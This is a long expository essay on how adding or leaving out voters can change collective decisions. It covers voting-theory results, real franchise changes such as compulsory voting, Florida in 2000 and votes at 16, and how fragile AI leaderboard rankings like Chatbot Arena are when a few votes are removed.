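Under the Borda rule, with 1 point for first place and 0.5 for second, members who draw from the first distribution give A an average of 0.583, B 0.5 and C 0.417. The second distribution swaps the scores of A and C. If the adversary assigns the first distribution to all eight billion members, A leads B by about 667 million points, and no small group can change that. If half the members get each distribution, all three options have the same expected total. The actual gap between two of them is typically about 60,000 points, so a small group can change the result.

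Xia proves that, for many common rules, the chance of k voters being able to change the winner by voting differently grows in proportion to k/√n and levels off once k reaches about √n. The result covers scoring rules with whole-number points, the single transferable vote, maximin and several other Condorcet rules. It requires that the allowed distributions can average out to the uniform distribution, as in the example, and that nobody alters the rankings afterwards. Scoring rules and Condorcet rules satisfy very different axioms, but they are equally sensitive by this measure, apart from constant factors.

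The proof also showed that under impartial culture with n voters, the chance that a single voter can gain by misreporting is on the order of 1/√n for the single transferable vote and most scoring rules. Earlier work had established this as an upper bound, but the best proven lower bound for these rules was on the order of 1/n⁶⁷. With eight billion voters, the two bounds are roughly 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶⁶³.

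Xia's general theorem divides problems of this kind into four cases.

| Situation | Chance that k voters can change the result |
|---|---|
| No electorate of this size can be changed by k voters | Zero |
| The adversary can't produce a typical electorate that even an unlimited group could change | Shrinks exponentially as n grows |
| The adversary can make the expected result a tie | Rises until k is about √n |
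| The expected result is clear, but a large enough group could overturn it | Exponentially small until k reaches a certain share of n, then rises sharply |

The fair coin falls under the third case and the 50.1% coin under the fourth. In the fourth case, the theorem doesn't cover values of k right at the threshold.

Altered rankings make small groups much more powerful. Xia shows that for the same common rules, if the second adversary can alter any fixed share ψ of the rankings, the chance that a single voter could then change the winner doesn't shrink as the electorate grows. If ψ is 0.01%, the adversary can alter 800,000 of eight billion rankings. Switching one vote from A to B changes the lead by two, so the adversary can move the lead by 1.6 million, about 18 times √n. That is nearly always enough to create a tie, which one person can then break.

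The altered rankings could represent an AI's mistakes about what people want. If 800,000 mistakes all favoured the same option, they would far outweigh the random variation among eight billion coin tosses. But they wouldn't change the outcome if the expected margin were large enough. With the 50.1% coin, the adversary would need to alter about 0.1% of the votes to produce a tie.

Xia also considers the harder task of misreporting preferences to make the last-place option win. With m options, and under any of these scoring rules except the one that gives a point to every option but the last, the chance that a group can do this is proportional to (k/√n)^(m−1). If k is a tenth of √n, and ignoring constants, a group can change the winner about one time in ten. It can make the last-place option win about one time in 100 when there are three options, and one time in a billion when there are ten.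 This is rarer because all the options have to be nearly tied, which requires m − 1 near-ties at once. A small group that changes the result therefore usually chooses between the leading options.

### Adding and removing voters

These results are about existing voters who change their votes, while a dispute over membership adds or removes voters. In an appendix, Xia asks how often a group can change the winner by adding at most k ballots of its choice or by deleting at most k existing ones.

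The chance again grows in proportion to k/√n. The proof covers the rules above, as well as plurality with a run-off and the Bucklin rule, which counts second places, then third places and so on until an option has a majority. The only exception is Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most pairwise votes, when it gives no points for pairwise ties.

The proof for scoring rules starts from an electorate in which two options are almost level. Adding one ballot that ranks the runner-up first and the winner last is enough to reverse their order, and so is removing one ballot with the opposite ranking. The same near-ties make an electorate sensitive to both changed votes and changed membership. With two options, a changed vote moves the lead by two and a new voter moves it by one, so it takes about twice as many new voters to have the same effect.

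Differences of this kind affect only the constants, which Xia's results leave unspecified. He warns that these constants may grow exponentially with the number of options, so the figure of 90,000 is a guide to scale and might be far off for a choice among many possible futures. The results for these rules also hold only for electorates above some unstated size.

The model also assumes that every member has at least some fixed minimum chance of drawing each ranking. This rules out, for example, an electorate in which nobody could want Hell. Xia regards this as the model's main limitation, although he thinks the altered rankings partly make up for it. Altering the rankings also relaxes the assumption that members' preferences are independent, which otherwise has a very strong effect.

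### When opinions move together

Eight billion independent draws leave almost no doubt about the overall split. With a fair coin, A's share of the core would typically be within 0.0006 percentage points of 50%. Nobody could predict human opinion that precisely, because people share teachers, news sources and experiences, so anything that changes one person's mind is likely to change others'. Uncertainty about the overall split therefore matters far more than random variation between individuals.

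Another model, called impartial anonymous culture, treats every possible count of the ballots as equally likely. With two options, A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so the chance that the lead is smaller than k is k/n, which is f. The table compares this model with the coin tosses and with a model in which A's share follows a bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

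| Newcomers who all oppose the winner | Fair coins | Bell curve | Every split equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 8 billion |
| 90,000 | 69% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| 100 million | practically certain | 20% | 1.25% |

The coin-toss model greatly exaggerates how often tiny groups affect the result. The chance that the 100 million disputed members would change it depends mostly on how likely a close result is, which can't be worked out from voting theory. Xia quotes the political scientist Hannu Nurmi, who called impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture "poor proxies of political electorates". For CEV, a close result is less likely if people's extrapolated wishes mostly agree, as Yudkowsky hoped they would on the most important questions.

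### Scattered mistakes and like-minded groups

So far we have assumed that the newcomers all vote the same way. This could be roughly true of a borderline group with distinctive interests, such as digital minds that want to protect their own legal status. But many mistakes about membership affect people with differing views. A clerical error that leaves people off a list, for instance, may have nothing to do with their opinions.

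Suppose a list leaves out each member of an evenly divided core with probability δ. The chance that the remaining members choose a different winner is arcsin(√δ)/π, or about √δ/π when δ is small. For large electorates, this chance doesn't depend on size. The table compares this with leaving out the same number of people who all supported the winner.

| Share left out of eight billion | Chance of a different winner, if left out at random | Chance of a different winner, if all had supported the winner |
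|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (80,000) | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% (800,000) | 0.3% | practically certain |
| 1% (80 million) | 3.2% | practically certain |
| 10% (800 million) | 10% | practically certain |

People who decide independently mostly cancel each other out, so k of them have roughly the effect of a bloc of √k. A hundred million people who vote by coin toss have about the influence of 10,000 who vote together. If the core isn't evenly divided, scattered mistakes in who is counted hardly matter. In the opening example, leaving out 100 million people at random from the core would reduce A's lead of 40 million by about half a million. A list can therefore be very incomplete and still give the right result, as long as the omissions are unrelated to what people want.

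Mathematicians call a voting rule's resistance to scattered changes in the votes its noise stability. *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) defines it for two options, with votes and results written as 1 or −1. If f is the voting rule, X is a random list of votes and Y is a partly randomized copy of X, the noise stability is the average of f(X) × f(Y), which equals the chance that the two results agree minus the chance that they differ.

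A dictatorship is the voting rule least affected by random vote reversals, as *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) points out. If each vote has a 1% chance of being reversed, a dictatorship's result changes 1% of the time, while a majority's changes 6.4% of the time. Comparisons are therefore interesting only among rules that give every voter a small influence.

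In *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz compared how well majority voting and other rules preserve a result when random errors affect votes independently. Their "majority is stablest" theorem shows that, in a large electorate whose members vote at random, no rule that favours neither option and gives no one much influence does noticeably better than majority voting. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows further that any low-influence rule with close to the best possible stability must be close to a majority vote, possibly with unequal weights.

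No rule that treats two options alike guards against scattered mistakes better than majority voting. A rule that favours one option can do better. If overturning a default takes a two-thirds vote, for example, a core of voters who toss coins would practically always keep the default, and random errors would never change that.

For more than two options, *Maximally Stable Gaussian Partitions with Discrete Applications* (2009) conjectures that plurality voting is the most stable low-influence rule. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations* (2020) covers three options when the new votes are only weakly correlated with the old ones, which is very different from a small change in membership. Stability against random errors is also weak evidence of stability against blocs. In an earlier example, one newcomer breaks a tie, and plurality elects an option that 65% of the core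 ranks last.

The mathematician Gil Kalai used noise stability in 2002 to study Condorcet's paradox. Suppose that every member picks one of the six rankings of A, B and C at random, and that the group votes on each pair of options. Let x be 1 if the group prefers A to B and −1 if it prefers B to A. Define y in the same way for B against C, and z for C against A. The group's preferences form a cycle exactly when x, y and z are all equal, and the quantity

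(1 + xy + yz + zx) / 4

is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

An individual's preference between A and B points the same way as their preference between B and C (x = y) in only two of the six rankings, ABC and CBA, so the correlation between x and y is −1/3. In a large electorate that uses majority voting, the average value of xy for the group's preferences is then −0.216. The same holds for yz and zx, so the chance of a cycle is (1 − 3 × 0.216)/4, or about 8.8%. The 2012 paper shows that majority voting, with or without weights, is essentially the only low-influence method that makes cycles as rare as possible.

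### How often joining backfires

Under a Condorcet rule, cycles and ties can leave someone worse off for having voted. This happens under every Condorcet rule in some election with four or more options, but the theorem doesn't show how often. Fishburn and Brams asked in 1983 whether the no-show paradox was rare enough to ignore. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2019), Hofbauer counts only three earlier papers on the question, all limited to three options.

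For six Condorcet rules, including maximin, Nanson's rule and Copeland's rule, Hofbauer, Felix Brandt and Martin Strobel measured how often at least one voter could get a better result by staying home. For small numbers of options, they found exact answers under impartial anonymous culture by using linear inequalities to describe the electorates where this happens and counting the whole-number solutions. Even for maximin with four options, this took 168 separate sets of inequalities.

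They also ran simulations, using up to a million random electorates for each combination of numbers of voters and options. In their spatial model, voters and options are random points in a square, and voters prefer closer options. The table shows the highest frequency they found for any number of voters. Black's rule elects the option that beats all others, or the Borda winner if there is none. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the option with the lowest Borda score, and Tideman's rule picks the option whose pairwise defeats add up to the smallest total.

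| Rule | 4 options, impartial culture | 4 options, spatial | 30 options, impartial culture | 30 options, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Baldwin | 3.9% | 0.4% | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| Nanson | 3.6% | 0.4% | 34.9% | 2.4% |
| Maximin | 1.0% | 0.1% | 28.0% | 2.3% |
| Tideman | 0.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 2.4% |
| Copeland | 7.0% | 0.9% | 31.2% | 4.3% |

The no-show paradox is common when there are many options and preferences are unstructured. With more realistic preferences, it is much rarer for every rule except Black's. With 30 options, Black's rule produces the paradox more often in the spatial model than with unstructured preferences. Hofbauer explains that a voter can manipulate Black's rule by abstaining only if this creates or removes an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Such an option rarely exists when there are many options and preferences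 are unstructured, so Black's rule then usually behaves like Borda's, which is immune to the paradox.

These peaks all occur in small electorates, with between 3 and 51 voters. For Copeland's rule with three options, the exact share of vulnerable electorates when n is odd is

(n⁴/192 − 5n²/96 + 3/64) / C(n + 5, 5),

where C(n + 5, 5) is the number of possible ballot counts. With 13 voters, this is 140 out of 8,568, or 1.63%, which is the maximum. For large n it approaches 0.625/n, and the same is true of Black's rule. With eight billion members, about one electorate in 13 billion would contain someone who could gain by staying away. The rate is higher under impartial culture, but Xia's upper bound still makes it fall at least as fast as 1/√n.

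Hofbauer also checked 315 sets of real rankings in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. In four of them, a voter could gain by abstaining under at least one of the six rules, but no voter could do so under maximin or Tideman's rule. He cautions that a meaningful conclusion would need much more data.

A borderline group can trigger the paradox more often than a single voter can, because its members may share a ranking. This matters for rules that eliminate options in rounds, such as the single transferable vote, which Ray studied in 1986. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026) examines the case where the options lie along a line. The paradox can still occur in that case. In the earlier example, 300 million newcomers changed the winner from their second choice to their last, and every ranking fit a line with B between A and C.

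One can work out how often this happens with three options. Let a be the share of the core that ranks ABC, b the share that ranks B first, b′ the share that ranks BCA, and c the share that ranks CBA. Newcomers who rank CBA can hurt themselves by joining if

c < b < a < 1/2 and a > 2b′.

As in the earlier example, if just enough newcomers who rank CBA join to put C ahead of B, the rule eliminates B instead of C, and A wins. If every combination of the four shares is equally likely, these conditions hold in one case in 36. Newcomers who rank ABC can hurt themselves in the mirror-image situation, so the total is one case in 18, or 5.6%.

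That figure applies when the group can be as large as necessary. If the group is limited to a small share f of the core, the chance is about 0.21 × f, which is about 0.26%, or one core in 380, for a group of up to 100 million who all share a ranking. The same group could change a two-option majority vote in 1.25% of cores if every split were equally likely. In models like these, a small group is therefore more likely to change the result than to regret doing so.

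## Elections whose electorate was enlarged

Probability models rest on assumptions about how close a decision is and what the newcomers want. Real elections provide some evidence on both. Governments have added large numbers of people to an electorate at once, by giving them the vote or by fining people who don't vote, and researchers have tried to measure what difference the added voters made.

The main difficulty is that ballots are secret, so officials can't remove the new voters' ballots and recount. Researchers have to estimate what the result would have been without them.

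Some studies compare places that changed their voting rules at different times. If a party's share of the vote rises by 12 percentage points in a state that makes voting compulsory and by 4 points in a neighbouring state that doesn't, the estimated effect of the law is 8 points. This estimate assumes that the party's share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both states. That assumption fails if, for example, the first state passed the law because its politics were already changing.

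Other studies simulate the missing votes. They multiply the number of people left out by the proportion who would have voted, split those votes between the candidates, and add them to the official count. This tests the flip condition, f × e > d, where f is now the new voters' share, e is their lean towards the runner-up, and d is the winner's lead. The studies take d from the official record but have to estimate f and e.

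### Compulsory voting

In *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, Fowler (2013) compares Australian states, which adopted compulsory voting at different times. He estimates that the policy raised turnout by 24 points and the Labor Party's shares of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points. In a two-party contest, a 7-point rise in the loser's vote share overturns any lead under 14 points, and a 10-point rise overturns any lead under 20, and few democratic elections are won by larger margins.

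One can work backwards from this estimate to the new voters' support for Labor. If new voters cast a share s of all votes, they raise a party's share by s times the difference between their support for the party and that of existing voters. Suppose turnout rose from 66% to 90%. The new voters then cast 27% of all votes, and a gain of 7 to 10 points would mean that their support for Labor was 26 to 38 points higher than existing voters'. If 45% of existing voters backed Labor, between 71% and 83% of new voters did. That is possible if previous non-voters were mostly poor, but it is high enough to suggest that something else contributed, such as Labor winning over existing voters in the states that adopted the law.

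The estimate from Switzerland is larger still. The canton of Vaud fined people who didn't vote. In *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* (2015), the political scientists Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid find that the fines raised support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 points, and they argue that the fines mainly brought in people with the lowest incomes. The magazine Pacific Standard reports an average effect of 19 points for referendums between 1908 and 1948, based on comparisons with similar regions where voting was optional. In *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation* (2018), the same team estimates that compulsory voting raised Vaud's turnout in federal referendums by 30 points.

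Austria's nine states also changed their compulsory voting laws at different times, with very different results. In *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending*, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) examined state and national elections from 1949 to 2010. Weakly enforced fines raised turnout by about 10 points, but the researchers found no evidence that they affected election results, how much governments spent or what they spent it on. Data on individuals suggest this is because the people whom the fines brought to the polls were more likely to have no party, little interest in politics and little information about it.

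The table shows the difference in preferences that would produce each result. The turnout figures before the change are assumptions made to allow the comparison.

| Place | Assumed change in turnout | f | Effect on vote shares | Difference between new and existing voters that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian states | 66% to 90% | 0.36 | 7 to 10 points to Labor | 26 to 38 points |
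| Vaud | 50% to 80% | 0.6 | 19 points to the left | 51 points |
| Austrian states | 80% to 90% | 0.125 | none found | close to zero |

The figure for Vaud is hard to believe. If 40% of the usual voters supported the left, 91% of the newcomers would have had to. If turnout had instead risen from 30% to 60%, newcomers would have made up half of all voters, and the gap between the two groups' support for the left would have shrunk to 38 points. But the study covers only one canton, so it is hard to rule out that Vaud's usual voters were also moving left for other reasons.

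In *If voting were mandatory, the U.S. would shift to the left. Discuss*, Bechtel and his co-authors argue that the stable shift they found doesn't fit random voting by people who vote only to avoid a fine. Random votes pull every result towards 50%, so they would help the left wherever its proposals were unpopular, but the effect would be smaller than the shift they found. Even if only 20% of the usual voters backed the left, random newcomers casting 37.5% of the votes would raise its share by only 11 points.

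Austria's f of 0.125 is ten times the share of the 100 million disputed members in the opening example, yet the newcomers apparently made no difference, because e was near zero. The finding is less reassuring about close elections, where a small effect could change the result without being detected. If the new Austrian voters had favoured a party by 8 points more than other voters did, its share would have risen by less than one point, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary changes between elections.

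Whether e is large can sometimes be guessed in advance. In the World Economic Forum's *The impact of compulsory voting on turnout and policy* (2016), the Austrian researchers write that they had no prior reason to expect people brought in by compulsion to want anything different from the average voter. They contrast this with reforms in earlier work, including Miller's 2008 study of women's suffrage in the United States. Suffrage was also a much bigger change, because it gave the vote to about as many people as already had it. When f is close to 1, newcomers can change the result by leaning one way only slightly more than the existing voters lean the other. Which side a change in turnout helps is often unclear. Bechtel and his co-authors list American studies in which higher turnout helps the Democrats and others in which it helps the Republicans.

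New voters can also change what governments do, whoever wins. Fowler compares Australia with other rich democracies and finds that compulsory voting significantly increased Australia's pension spending. Some of the increase may have come from Labor winning more seats, and some from every party courting poorer voters.

### Florida in 2000

Most changes to election law are far smaller than compulsory voting. *How election rules affect who wins* works through an imaginary law that makes voting harder in a state with a million eligible voters. The law deters 720 Democratic and 480 Republican supporters, a net gain of 240 votes for the Republicans. The Democrats still win with 50.989% of the vote. The deterred group is small and only 60% Democratic, so f and e are both low, and the Democrats' lead of about two points is many times larger than any the law could overturn.

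The same law would have been decisive in Florida in 2000, where the result settled the presidential election. The website ProCon gives the official totals as 2,912,790 votes for George W. Bush and 2,912,253 for Al Gore, a lead of 537 in 5.8 million. If Florida's eligible voters had all tossed fair coins, the lead would typically have been about 2,400. A law that shifts 240 votes per million eligible people would shift at least 1,400 there.

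Florida also barred many people with felony convictions from voting, including people who had served their sentences. In *Democratic Contraction?*, Uggen and Manza (2002) estimated how such people would have voted across the United States. They note that felons are disproportionately poor or from racial minorities, so barring them takes more votes from Democrats than from Republicans. They conclude that at least one Republican presidential victory would have gone the other way if former felons could have voted, and that the bans also decided some Senate elections. In a passage that ProCon quotes, they wrote that the 2000 election "would almost certainly have been reversed".

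Gore would have won Florida with very few more votes. The table shows how many former felons would have had to vote to change the result, depending on how they split between the two candidates.

| Gore's share of the added votes | e | Added votes needed | As a share of the votes cast (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | about 1,350 | 0.02% |
| 60% | 0.2 | about 2,700 | 0.05% |
| 55% | 0.1 | about 5,400 | 0.09% |
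| 51% | 0.02 | about 26,900 | 0.46% |
| 50% or less | zero or negative | no number is enough | – |

The main objection to the simulation is that it infers former felons' behaviour from that of other people. It assumes that they would have voted in substantial numbers and chosen candidates as people of similar backgrounds do. Later researchers studied felons themselves. *Did Disfranchisement Laws Help Elect President Bush?* (2012) recalculates the Florida result using the turnout of former felons in Georgia and North Carolina in 2000 and in Florida in 2008, and estimates their preferences from surveys and party registrations. According to the Miami New Times, Marc Meredith and Michael Morse analysed Florida data from 2007 to 2011 and found that former felons seldom vote and aren't reliably liberal.

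The former felons' preferences matter more than their low turnout, because a few thousand votes would have been enough to change the result. If 55% of those who voted had chosen Gore, even a very low turnout would probably have elected him, whereas if 55% had chosen Bush, a higher turnout would only have added to Bush's lead. The claim about 2000 therefore depends on whether more than half of the group would have chosen Gore, and a survey that is off by a few points can get that wrong.

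The new voters in Vaud may have moved results by 19 points, but many referendums would have ended the same way without them. In Florida, 2,700 added votes splitting 60–40 for Gore would have raised his share by less than 0.005 points, yet that would have been enough to make him president.

In 2018 about 65% of Florida's voters approved a measure to restore the vote to most felons, who could not vote on it.

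### Votes at 16

The voting age is the closest everyday example of a sharp line drawn through a vague category. People acquire political judgment gradually and at different ages, but the law has to set a single age. In the United Kingdom, lowering the voting age by one day would add about 1,800 people to the electorate, or fewer than three in each parliamentary constituency. Lowering it from 18 to 16 adds about 2,000 in each.

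The voting age is 18 for the UK Parliament but already 16 for the Scottish and Welsh parliaments and for local elections in Scotland and Wales (Mata, *What is the current UK voting age?*). The government's Representation of the People Bill would make it 16 for every UK election. People could register from the age of 14, so that no one misses an election that falls just after their 16th birthday (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Votes at 16*, 2026). The House of Commons held its final vote on the bill on 2 September 2026 (Ayes and Noes, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026), and the House of Lords began examining it line by line during the autumn.

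Some of the Lords' amendments, listed in the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), concern the minimum voting age. One would replace "16" with "17", and its sponsors say they want to find out why the government chose 16. Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, would keep the age at 18 and require a referendum on lowering it. His text would let ministers decide by regulation who could vote in that referendum, including whether 16-year-olds could.

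The House of Lords Library estimates that about 1.6 million residents are aged 16 or 17, less than 3% of the population over 16, but some of them don't have the nationality required to vote. O'Grady (2026), in *Will lowering the voting age change Britain's political landscape?*, estimates that 1.3 million would qualify, compared with an electorate of around 47 million.

In a poll of 500 people aged 16 and 17, reported in Reporter.gr's *Οι Βρετανοί μειώνουν το ηλικιακό εκλογικό όριο στα 16 χρόνια*, only 18% said they would certainly vote if there were an election the next day. But the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) reports that people who get the vote at 16 or 17 tend to turn out more than people who first get it at 18 or later, perhaps because most still live at home and go to school. The society campaigns for a voting age of 16, but Tabahriti and Muvija M (2025),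 in *UK to lower voting age to 16 in landmark electoral reform*, cite the House of Commons Library for the same point.

Turnout at the 2024 general election was 59.7%, or about 28 million votes. The next table applies the flip condition to the national vote, treating it as a two-party contest.

| Turnout among the 1.3 million | f | Largest national lead they could overturn if they split 65–35 | The same if they all voted one way |
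|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.008 | 0.25 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 0.023 | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 100% | 0.046 | 1.4 points | 4.6 points |

The effect would be smaller if the new voters split their support among several parties, because a vote for a third party does not change the gap between the first two. Tabahriti and Muvija M also report that, according to the Commons Library's summary of research, lowering the voting age had no impact on election outcomes in countries that have already done so. Judging by the table, this proves little, because an effect of under one point would be very hard to detect in a handful of elections but would still decide a close one.

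In British general elections, however, each constituency elects whoever comes first there, so the flip condition applies separately to 650 constituencies, each with its own margin. The Lords Library cites an official analysis of the 2017 election, which found 88 constituencies where residents aged 16 and 17 outnumbered the winner's majority. That count is an upper limit, because changing all 88 seats would take every one of them voting for the runner-up. According to ONS (2017), the Office for National Statistics estimated the age group by ageing the 14- and 15-year-olds of 2015 by two years, and some residents can't vote.

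If half of the 2,000 new voters in an average constituency turned out and split 60–40 in favour of the runner-up, they would cut the majority by 200 votes, a tenth of the number of new voters. If the majorities in the 88 seats were spread evenly between zero and the size of the age group, about nine seats would change hands. The true figure would probably be lower, since the party that young people prefer often already holds the seat or is too far behind to win it.

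A published estimate happens to give the same number for a different question. In July 2025, *MAPPED*, an article for the broadcaster GB News (Bertah, 2025), relayed another outlet's analysis in which nine seats that Reform UK was expected to win could go to Labour instead. By February 2026, O'Grady wrote that the Green Party would gain most "by far", followed by the Liberal Democrats, with Labour benefiting less, and that the new voters were unlikely to make a decisive difference in a general election.

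The shift took seven months, during which the size of the group hardly changed. Estimates of e for people who have never voted are guesses, mostly based on slightly older people. In an article carried by Great Yorkshire Radio, the election analyst Will Jennings sees no reason to expect 16- and 17-year-olds to vote very differently from those nearest to them in age. But the youngest existing voters keep changing their minds too, and The Week's *Who stands to gain* quotes a BBC reporter who says there is too little polling of 16- and 17-year-olds to be confident.

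This uncertainty matters for the charge that governments change who can vote to suit themselves. Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* reports a Lords debate in which Udny-Lister accused Labour of "gerrymandering the franchise". Baroness Coffey agreed that the government saw an advantage, but warned it that as many young people might vote for Reform or the Greens as for Labour. The minister, Baroness Taylor, answered that her critics couldn't have it both ways. But both criticisms can be true, because a government may try to benefit from a change and misjudge who will gain from it. If e is this hard to predict, though, choosing an electorate for its result is unreliable, at least when the group is small.

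Another amendment, the UK Parliament's *Lord Pack's amendment, After Clause 84*, would require an independent review of the bill's effects, including the proportion of votes cast by 16- and 17-year-olds that help to elect a candidate. This proportion wouldn't show whether those votes changed the result, because a vote for a candidate who wins by 10,000 helps to elect them even though they would have won without it.

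The Political Quarterly cites an earlier estimate that 2.3 million immigrants in England and Wales couldn't vote in the 2015 general election. That is nearly twice as many people as would gain the vote if the voting age were lowered to 16, but their exclusion is debated less. Many of these immigrants have paid taxes for years.

### Parties and voters react

The flip condition requires fixed options and fixed preferences, and in elections neither stays fixed for long. O'Grady suggests that a party that promised to abolish tuition fees would attract many 16- and 17-year-olds. That promise would change the options for voters of all ages, and older voters who dislike it may leave the party. The result would then reflect both the new voters' ballots and their influence on the parties, and comparisons between states or cantons can't separate the two effects.

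Newcomers can also influence existing voters directly. The Electoral Reform Society reports evidence from Germany that younger voters affect how their families discuss politics. In Scotland, two-thirds of adults opposed votes at 16 before the voting age was lowered from 18, and afterwards up to 60% supported it. A majority apparently favoured whichever voting age was in force. Many existing voters seem to have changed their minds, so the newcomers' own votes are not the only thing keeping the voting age at 16.

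The new voters' views also change over time. Some British women gained the vote in 1918 and the rest about ten years later, and O'Grady notes that this gave the Conservatives an advantage for decades, until it reversed this century. An estimate of e made in the 1920s would have been right for the next few elections but would eventually have had the wrong sign. If a decision is made once and never revisited, when views are measured could matter as much as who is counted.

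Evidence conflicts on whether new voters keep voting. In Vaud, the rise in turnout disappeared quickly when voting stopped being compulsory. In Austria, Scotland and Germany, according to the Electoral Reform Society, people who could vote at 16 or 17 were more likely to vote in their twenties than people who had to wait until 18. If so, lowering the voting age also raises turnout in later elections among people who would have been eligible by then anyway.

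Nobody disputed that the people in these cases were human. Opponents of votes at 16 argue about maturity, and supporters of bans on voting by felons argue about punishment. Researchers could estimate what the excluded people wanted by asking 18-year-olds, former prisoners in other states, or people on similar incomes, though they still disagreed about the direction of the effect in Florida. For heavily altered people and digital minds, there would be no comparable group to ask. Their numbers might also be unknown, whereas a census can count 16-year-olds.

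## Preference data re-analysed with some people left out

Researchers who collect people's judgments of AI systems record each judgment, so they can check how the result changes when some people are left out, which secret ballots prevent in elections. They delete some of the judgments or give them less weight, keep the rest of the data and the aggregation rule the same, and compute the result again.

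How much the result changes depends on which votes are left out. Removing very few votes can overturn a ranking if they are chosen to have the most effect, while leaving out a whole category of people sometimes changes very little.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two AI language models at once and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The votes produce a ranking that AI companies use to judge their models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

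The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for rating players by the results of their matches. Each language model i gets a score θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a lead of 3 wins about 95% of the time. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena counts every win or loss as two matches with the same result, and every tie as one win and one loss.

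Testing every possible pair of votes would mean fitting the scores about 1.65 billion times, and testing larger sets would be infeasible, so Huang and her co-authors use a shortcut from statistics.

1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and take the top model and its closest rival.
2. For each vote, calculate how fast the gap between the two models would shrink if that vote counted slightly less. This is the vote's influence.
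3. Assume that influences add up, and select the votes that together shrink the gap the most.
4. Delete those votes, fit the scores again exactly, and check whether the order has reversed. If it hasn't, try the next closest rival.

The last step is an exact recomputation, so every reported reversal is real. But the shortcut can miss votes that matter only in combination, so a ranking that passes the test might still be fragile. The whole check took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

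Surprising results have the most influence on a model's score. With the best-fitting scores, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose a model loses to a weak opponent that it had a 95% chance of beating. Deleting that loss removes 0.95 of an expected win and no actual win, so the model's score has to rise to make the two totals equal again. Deleting a loss to an equally good opponent removes only half an expected win, so the score rises less.

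On Chatbot Arena, deleting two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to change the leader. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, had lost to a much weaker model, first Vicuna-13b on a question about packaging Python code, and then StripedHyena-Nous-7b on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Without these losses, it swaps places with GPT-4-1106-preview, another version. Huang and her co-authors describe the direction of the swap inconsistently, but deleting a model's losses should help it. Deleting three votes changed the top five, and deleting one changed the top ten.

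They ran the same check on other platforms, and on basketball and tennis results for comparison. They also deleted 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each data set.

| Data set | Votes or matches | Deletions that changed first place | Share | Leader unchanged after random 1% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77% of runs |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 100% |
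| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 100% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 100% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 100% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 100% |

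MT-bench was the only AI benchmark that kept its leader when Huang and her co-authors deleted the most damaging 1%. They suggest this is because experts, mostly graduate students, judged answers to 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones. Users of the other platforms ask whatever they like, and many of their questions, such as requests for poems or film recommendations, may not separate good models.

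MT-bench is also fairly robust with AI judges, so the questions probably matter more than the judges' expertise. It probably also helps that MT-bench compares only six models, which leaves more room for a clear gap between first and second. When Huang and her co-authors removed every match involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, the number of votes they had to delete to change the top model rose from 2 to 38. Removing the models in second to fifth place raised it to 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes.

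A ranking can allow for uncertainty by treating models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Chatbot Arena publishes such a ranking, which is steadier than one that ignores uncertainty, but deleting 29 votes still changed which models ranked first.

### Damaging votes and random votes

The two Chatbot Arena votes are the most damaging deletion the search could find. No sensible rule about who may vote would leave out exactly these two and keep the other 57,475. When Huang and her co-authors asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it preferred the ones the voters had rejected, so one might defend the deletion by calling the votes mistakes. But a rule that removed every vote a strong AI disagreed with would also delete many others, including some of the rival model's losses, and its overall effect could favour either model.

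The Arena data also consist of individual votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the voters aren't identified and that one person may have voted several times, so nobody can use these data to find out what would happen without a particular person, let alone without everyone of a particular age or country.

Random deletion is a better guide to what careless record-keeping would do. When 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes were deleted at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 runs, even though the roughly 575 votes lost were nearly 300 times as many as the search needed. With 0.1% deleted, it stayed first in 97% of runs. On the other platforms, random deletion never changed the leader.

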